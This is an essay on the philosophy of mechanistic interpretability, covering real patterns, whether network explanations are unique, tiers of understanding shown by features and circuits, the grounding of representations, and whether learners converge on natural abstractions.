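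The test can be applied to networks. Park and colleagues found that words in the same WordNet category share a component in Gemma's unembedding vectors. Someone transmitting those vectors could send the "animal" component once, then the remainder for each word. This would save nothing with shuffled vectors, which have no shared component. The right angles between a parent category's vector and the step from it to a child category's vector fail the test, because shuffled vectors have them too and the receiver would learn nothing about the words from them.

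Dennett also rules out shortening the description by giving every picture a name and transmitting only the name. A scheme with a name for every possible picture of 900 dots needs names of up to 900 bits. For the same reason, the length of a map from a network to an algorithm has to count as part of the description.

Dennett also accepts that the same data can contain several real patterns, each of which describes the data more briefly than the complete list. Some philosophers object that there are endless ways to divide data into pattern and noise, so if any pattern is real, all of them are. Martínez and a co-author stay closer to Dennett and derive a criterion from conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces some data when other information is already given. Such a measure can show whether a second pattern adds anything once the first is known. Compression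 alone is also not enough for explanation, since, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe, zipping a file makes it shorter but no easier to understand.

By this standard, some levels in networks are real, including the parts of the car circuit and the component that animal words share. This is a mild realism, which treats them as real in the way centers of gravity are and allows other descriptions of the same network to be equally real.

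### The case for one true explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the stronger argument that a network that does well on new data must have picked up regularities, and that its internal computations are already an explanation of how it arrives at its answers. They call the ideal form of this explanation the ur-explanation. A researcher's explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer, so agreement about the final answer is not enough. The explanation must also refer to things that exist in the network, give a causal chain without gaps, and make predictions that could turn out false.

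Ayonrinde and Jaburi support this with the no-miracles argument from the philosophy of science. Scientific theories accurately predict things nobody had yet observed, and this success would be a miracle if the theories were far from true and entities such as electrons did not exist. Similarly, they argue, the success of networks on new data is a reason to think that their representations correspond to something. They also apply the argument to researchers' explanations. If an explanation correctly predicts the activations at every layer, and interventions confirm it, that is a reason to think that it approximates the ur-explanation, which they hold is unique.

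Researchers have to make choices to find the best explanation of a network. Guaranteeing a model's safety takes more precision than steering it roughly, so the best explanation depends on its purpose. It also depends on theory, since anyone who trains a sparse autoencoder has already assumed that features are linear and rarely active. There can still be a single fact of the matter about the network, just as maps at different scales can show the same coastline.

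### When several explanations fit equally well

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* challenges the idea that a network's behavior has a unique explanation. Its main example is a network small enough to search exhaustively, with two hidden layers of three neurons, trained to compute XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). The search found 85 different circuits (subsets of neurons and connections) that reproduced the behavior perfectly, and each could be interpreted as a combination of logic gates in about 536 ways on average. A search in the other direction started from two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to map them perfectly onto the network.

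A simpler network shows how this can happen. It has a single hidden layer and computes XOR as 0.5 + 0.5x − 1.5y − 0.5z, with these values for its three hidden neurons:

| Inputs | x | y | z | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both false | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Exactly one true | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both true | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The neuron y means "both", and z means "neither". If we count x as on when it exceeds 0.5, it means "at least one", and the network computes "at least one and not both". If we count x as on when it exceeds 1.5, it means "both", and the network computes "not both and not neither". The two readings fit all the activations on every input.

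A realist can answer that x holds a count of the true inputs, and that the two gates are rough descriptions of this count. This reply is fair here because the study allowed only logic gates as explanations, and a richer vocabulary would merge some of the competing explanations. Others would remain, since many of the 85 circuits differ in which neurons they include.

Williams and colleagues would accept some of this variety because they reject the search for a single correct way of dividing a network into parts. They think researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports prediction, intervention and causal understanding for a given purpose, and that science often needs several models that do not reduce to one another. On this view, an account of single features need not conflict with an account of whole circuits. But the view does not help when two explanations answer the same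 question at the same level and contradict each other, a situation that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* was designed to produce. The paper compares it to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different entities but make identical predictions. Physicists accept this, and interpretability researchers could too if they wanted only prediction and control.

The problem worsened with network size, with the median number of circuit-based explanations rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, though the decrease was no longer significant beyond four gates. Large language models are much bigger and more versatile than these networks, so the results do not show which effect would be stronger in them. Choosing the simplest explanation helps little, because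 many candidates are about equally simple. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's paper, proposes a framework for comparing explanations by their virtues, the qualities that make one better than another.

The problem extends to practical work on circuits. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested combinations of seven choices that an analyst could reasonably make either way, and found that the evidence for circuits did not hold up across them. Its concern was explanations that end up in statements to regulators, where a reader may assume there is only one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scan analysis that detected activity in a dead fish, distinguishes this problem from random error. More data and training runs reduce random error, but they cannot distinguish between explanations that fit equally well.

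When applied to explanations, the no-miracles argument therefore needs the extra premise that few wrong explanations would have succeeded. In the XOR network thousands succeed, so success is unsurprising and is little evidence for any one of them. The ur-explanation may still be unique, but existing tests cannot identify it. Non-uniqueness most threatens the claim that a network runs one particular algorithm. The claim that animal words share a component is safer, because a rival description would also have to account for that component.

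### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz make the most detailed case that findings about features and circuits are evidence of understanding. They start from Wittgenstein's remark that one kind of understanding consists in "seeing connections" and distinguish three forms of understanding that build on one another.

**Conceptual understanding** connects the many appearances of one thing. One example is a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. It is active for descriptions of the bridge in different languages, phrases that refer to it without naming it, and photographs of it. It responds weakly to similar bridges but reaches its highest values only for this one. When researchers amplified the latent, the model mentioned the bridge in answers on unrelated subjects, including one about the food at McDonald's.

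Ayonrinde and Jaburi take three conditions for representation from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding: the activation must carry information about the property, the model must use that information, and the activation must be able to misrepresent the property. For instance, a model made to treat a cherry as yellow is getting something wrong, which is possible only if its activations are about cherries. The Golden Gate latent clearly carries information about the bridge. Amplifying it shows that it can influence answers, but only at a strength the model would not normally reach, so this is weaker evidence of what the latent does in ordinary use. A better test of use would be to remove the latent and check whether the model can still answer questions about the bridge.

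**State-of-the-world understanding** connects features into facts and keeps them up to date. The best evidence comes from Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Researchers trained a probe for each of the 64 squares and could read the whole board from the activations with almost perfect accuracy. Earlier attempts to find linear representations of "black" and "white" had failed, but the probes worked once researchers looked for "mine" and "yours", relative to the player whose turn it was. When they edited the activations to change a square, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the new board. This is strong evidence because the researchers know the exact state of the board, which the model never saw, and because the edits had the predicted effects.

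**Principled understanding** replaces many memorized facts with the rule behind them. The addition network at first memorized its training examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. By then it had learned a method that scores each possible answer c for the sum of a and b as

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

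where the sum runs over a few frequencies k. For 55 + 71 the angles match exactly at c = 13, so every term is 1. With k = 1 alone, the wrong answer 14 scores 0.998, which is hard to distinguish from 1. With k = 40 alone, 14 scores −0.61, but 61 scores 0.998. With both together, 13 scores 2, 14 scores 0.39 and 61 scores 0.11. The real network used five frequencies. Researchers who disabled the circuit or everything outside it at different points in training found that the general method had formed before accuracy on new sums jumped. The jump came when a penalty on large weights had cleared away the memorized answers.

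This is the clearest case of a network moving from instances to a principle, and it meets the demanding requirement of producing correct answers for cases the network has never seen. But the network is tiny and was trained on one task, with a penalty that favored simple solutions. Evidence that large language models work the same way is weaker.

### Many mechanisms at once

Beckmann and Queloz themselves point out the main complication, which is that large models usually solve a problem by several routes in parallel. For "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one route in a Claude model makes every sport a more likely answer because of the words "plays" and "sport", while another favors basketball because of the name. For sums such as 36 + 59, some components estimate the size of the answer while others determine its last digits. Even Othello-GPT seems to rely partly on local rules, such as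 one that applies only when a piece has just been played on square A4 and its neighbors are in a certain state. Researchers studying logical arguments found a circuit that processed the form of an argument correctly, but components that responded to the plausibility of its content could outweigh that circuit.

Many philosophers hold that deep understanding means explaining a great deal with few principles, and by that standard a collection of rules of thumb falls short. Beckmann and Queloz reply that people need simple principles because their working memory is small. A network can run a thousand narrow rules at once, so simplicity may be a requirement of human understanding rather than of understanding in general.

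This reply is convincing only if the narrow rules cover the cases that matter. Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, points to tests in which models do much worse on altered versions of familiar tasks. Such cases show whether someone has a principle or a set of rules that imitates it, so the dispute is partly empirical. The results on shared features are also mixed. Anthropic's swap of France for China correctly changed the answers to several questions, but most swaps of that type failed at normal strength.

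### Two ways of confusing the levels

Language models are trained to predict the next word, but knowing this tells us almost nothing about the algorithm they use, which could be a table of word counts or a simulation of an Othello board. Kelly explains this with Marr's levels, in response to critics who often say that a language model merely matches patterns or predicts the next word. Next-word prediction correctly describes what the model is trained to do, which is Marr's computational level, but the algorithm is a separate level. Kelly compares the critics' description to describing a river as gravity acting on water, which is true but doesn't explain the shape of the drainage system.

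The opposite mistake is to treat the discovery of an algorithm as proof that the network understands. Someone may discover exactly how a network represents spatial relations and still not know whether it understands space, because that depends on what understanding is. Kelly finds a gap in each of the usual descriptions of language models. Accounts based on training leave out the internal organization, accounts based on circuits explain only pieces of the model, and accounts in terms of thinking describe behavior without its mechanism. Kelly's proposal that language models are large systems for compressing representations could fill these gaps, but it would need predictions that distinguish it from the other three accounts.

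If understanding means forming connections that generalize to new cases, then findings about mechanisms are the right evidence for it, and the addition network and Othello-GPT have some understanding. If understanding also requires experience, responsibility for one's claims or contact with the things one talks about, a circuit diagram alone cannot establish it. Beckmann and Queloz claim only that networks have structures that function like parts of human understanding, and the evidence for that claim is stronger for small networks than for large ones.

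### Whether the features are about anything

A model trained on text learns how the word "Paris" relates to other words, which raises the long-debated question of how its activations could be about the city. The philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière call this the vector grounding problem. They argue that the only kind of grounding essential to solving it is referential grounding, which connects a representation to the thing it stands for. Bodies and senses may matter for other reasons.

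Coelho Mollo and Millière borrow two conditions from theories of representation in biology. For an internal state to represent something, it must carry information about that thing through some causal route, and a history of selection must have given it the job of carrying that information. A frog's fly detector meets both conditions, because flies set it off and frogs that had it caught more food. In a language model, information about Paris, for example, reaches the model through text written by people, and training is the selection. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that language models can meet both conditions, and that further training on human preferences makes this easier to see, since people reward answers for being true as well as for sounding likely.

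It is debatable what training selects features for. Next-word training rewards a feature for "unicorn" in the same way as one for "Paris", so the function of both may only be to help predict what people write. Probes can show what information a feature carries, and interventions can show what it currently does, but neither shows why training produced it. One could compare the same feature before and after training on human feedback, and check whether it has come to track the facts where they differ from common phrasing.

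A model might have features that refer to Paris even though its statements about Paris rest on no evidence that anyone could trace. Kelly argues that compression keeps the general forms of text but loses the links between particular statements and their sources. A model can learn what a citation looks like, for example, and produce one that points to no existing paper.

### Two readings of convergence

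Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a strong argument that networks mirror the world. They say that training data inherits its structure from the world, and that networks succeed on new data to the extent that they learn this structure. They suggest that the no-miracles argument could explain the platonic representation hypothesis, with networks becoming more alike because they all approach the true structure of the process that generated their data.

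Selection is another explanation for why theories and networks predict well. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued that the accuracy of scientific theories is no miracle, because inaccurate theories do not last. Training literally selects for accuracy, because it repeatedly changes a network's weights to improve its predictions. This explains success on the training data but not on new data, so realists can still argue that networks succeed on new data because they have captured real structure. However, a model can predict well without the right structure. Ancient astronomers predicted the positions of planets using systems of circles that do not exist, and ResNet-50 classified photographs well by relying largely on texture, which does not determine what an object is.

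Huh and colleagues also offered a theory of what networks converge on. In an idealized setting, they argued, certain networks learn to represent how often two things occur together, measured by pointwise mutual information:

PMI(i, j) = log [ P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) ]

This is close to the deflationary account, according to which networks learn which words occur together. The quantity M that Nava and Wyart used to explain hierarchies is in fact a function of PMI:

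M = 2 · (e^PMI − 1) / (e^PMI + 1)

The two sides therefore largely agree about what networks learn but disagree about what it records. Huh and colleagues take the things that occur together to be events in the world, with text and images as different views of them. Their derivation assumes that each view preserves everything about the events. For the deflationary side, the things that occur together are words, which people choose for many reasons besides describing the world.

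A network's geometry could follow which words appear together or what the texts say, and the word "whale" can help distinguish these two readings. English texts often mention whales together with fish, nets and the sea, although most are consistent with a whale being a mammal. The vector for "whale" should lie near the vectors for fish if the geometry follows which words appear together, but share more with those for "dog" and "bat" if it follows what the texts say. A stricter test would intervene on the model to see whether it uses the fish component or the mammal component when asked if whales breathe air. A high alignment score between two language models cannot replace such a test, because both models may have learned from the same text.

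Agreement between image and language models is better evidence for realism, since photographs are not made of words. The agreement is real but modest, and mostly concerns which items the models place near each other. People also choose what to photograph and what to write in captions, so both kinds of data reflect shared human interests as well as a shared world.

The strongest evidence that networks can recover hidden structure comes from artificial settings where researchers know the true answer. Othello-GPT learned to represent the board from lists of moves, and transformers trained on a known random process arranged their activations in the pattern that theory predicts. In both cases the structure belonged to the process that generated the data and was not explicit in the data. A network may, however, represent that structure in terms that suit its task. Othello-GPT represented the squares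 as "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white, because that was useful for predicting the next move. For ordinary text, the process behind the data includes the world, writers' knowledge and habits, and the conventions of writing, and nobody has a separate description of all this to compare with the network.

### Natural abstractions

The natural abstraction hypothesis, associated with the researcher John Wentworth, gives a reason why different minds might settle on the same concepts. Most details of a physical system have no effect far away, and those that do can be summarized briefly. Someone across the room from a heater needs to know its temperature, not the motion of each of its molecules. If the world determines which summaries are useful at a distance, people and networks should find the same ones.

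Wentworth and David Lorell have given a probabilistic version of this. Suppose X and Y are separate observations, such as photographs of a dog's head and of its tail. A summary is a natural latent if X gives no further information about Y once the summary is known, and if the summary can be worked out from either X or Y alone. For this example, suppose that "breed" has both properties.

Suppose one network has a summary A with the first property, and another has a summary B with the second. Once A is fixed, X and Y are independent. If B could still vary, X would reveal B, and B would reveal something about Y, which contradicts their independence. So A determines B. If both summaries have both properties, each determines the other, and the two networks have the same concept in different codes.

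This argument supports convergence, but only under demanding assumptions. Both networks must assign the same probabilities to the same observations, which is not true of a model trained on photographs and one trained on text. Real concepts meet the two conditions only roughly, since a labrador's tail resembles a golden retriever's and many dogs are mixtures. The result also concerns the information in the networks, not its geometry. Two networks could represent exactly the same concept of "breed" with different distances and angles, so a low alignment score would not refute the hypothesis, nor would a high one confirm it. A closer test would check whether one network's summary can be predicted from the other's and whether the two summaries have the same effects under intervention.

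Whether all capable learners converge on the same concepts matters for interpretability. If they do, there should be few of what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call "alien concepts," which matter to a network's computation but which people could never grasp. Most studies of hierarchies could not detect alien concepts, because they start from categories that people have already named, such as those in WordNet. Finding that a network represents birds and mammals shows that it shares some human categories, but not how many other categories it has.

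### "As above, so below"

Discussions of levels sometimes include the looser idea that a single order repeats at every scale, from a network's smallest features to its broadest concepts, and perhaps outside the network too. The idea's usual slogan, "as above, so below", paraphrases a line from the Emerald Tablet, a medieval text attributed to the legendary sage Hermes Trismegistus. Alchemists took the line to mean that the heavens and earthly matter follow the same order.

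The idea that levels of abstraction inside a network correspond to one another is too vague to test as it stands, because any two complicated things are alike in some respect. To make it testable, someone has to name the relation that is supposed to repeat and say how to measure it. If the relation is the step from a concept to its parent, for example, the idea predicts that one map, fitted on cities and their countries, also leads from countries to regions and from athletes to their sports. That map should work nearly as well as one fitted on the new pairs, both for reading a parent from its child and for editing the model's answer. Maps fitted on cities assigned to random countries should fail.

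Sakata and colleagues came close to running this test, and their results go against the idea, because edits worked less well when they used a map from another depth or domain. The fractal of belief states repeats exactly, but its scales are unrelated to abstraction.

If every branch of a tree of categories divides in the same way, each branch is a small copy of the whole, and a network that learned the tree from word co-occurrence would show a similar arrangement at every level. That result would be evidence of a repeating order in the words people use. To support a claim beyond that, the same relation would have to appear in a network trained on data with no human categories in it, such as weather measurements, and someone would have to predict its form before looking.
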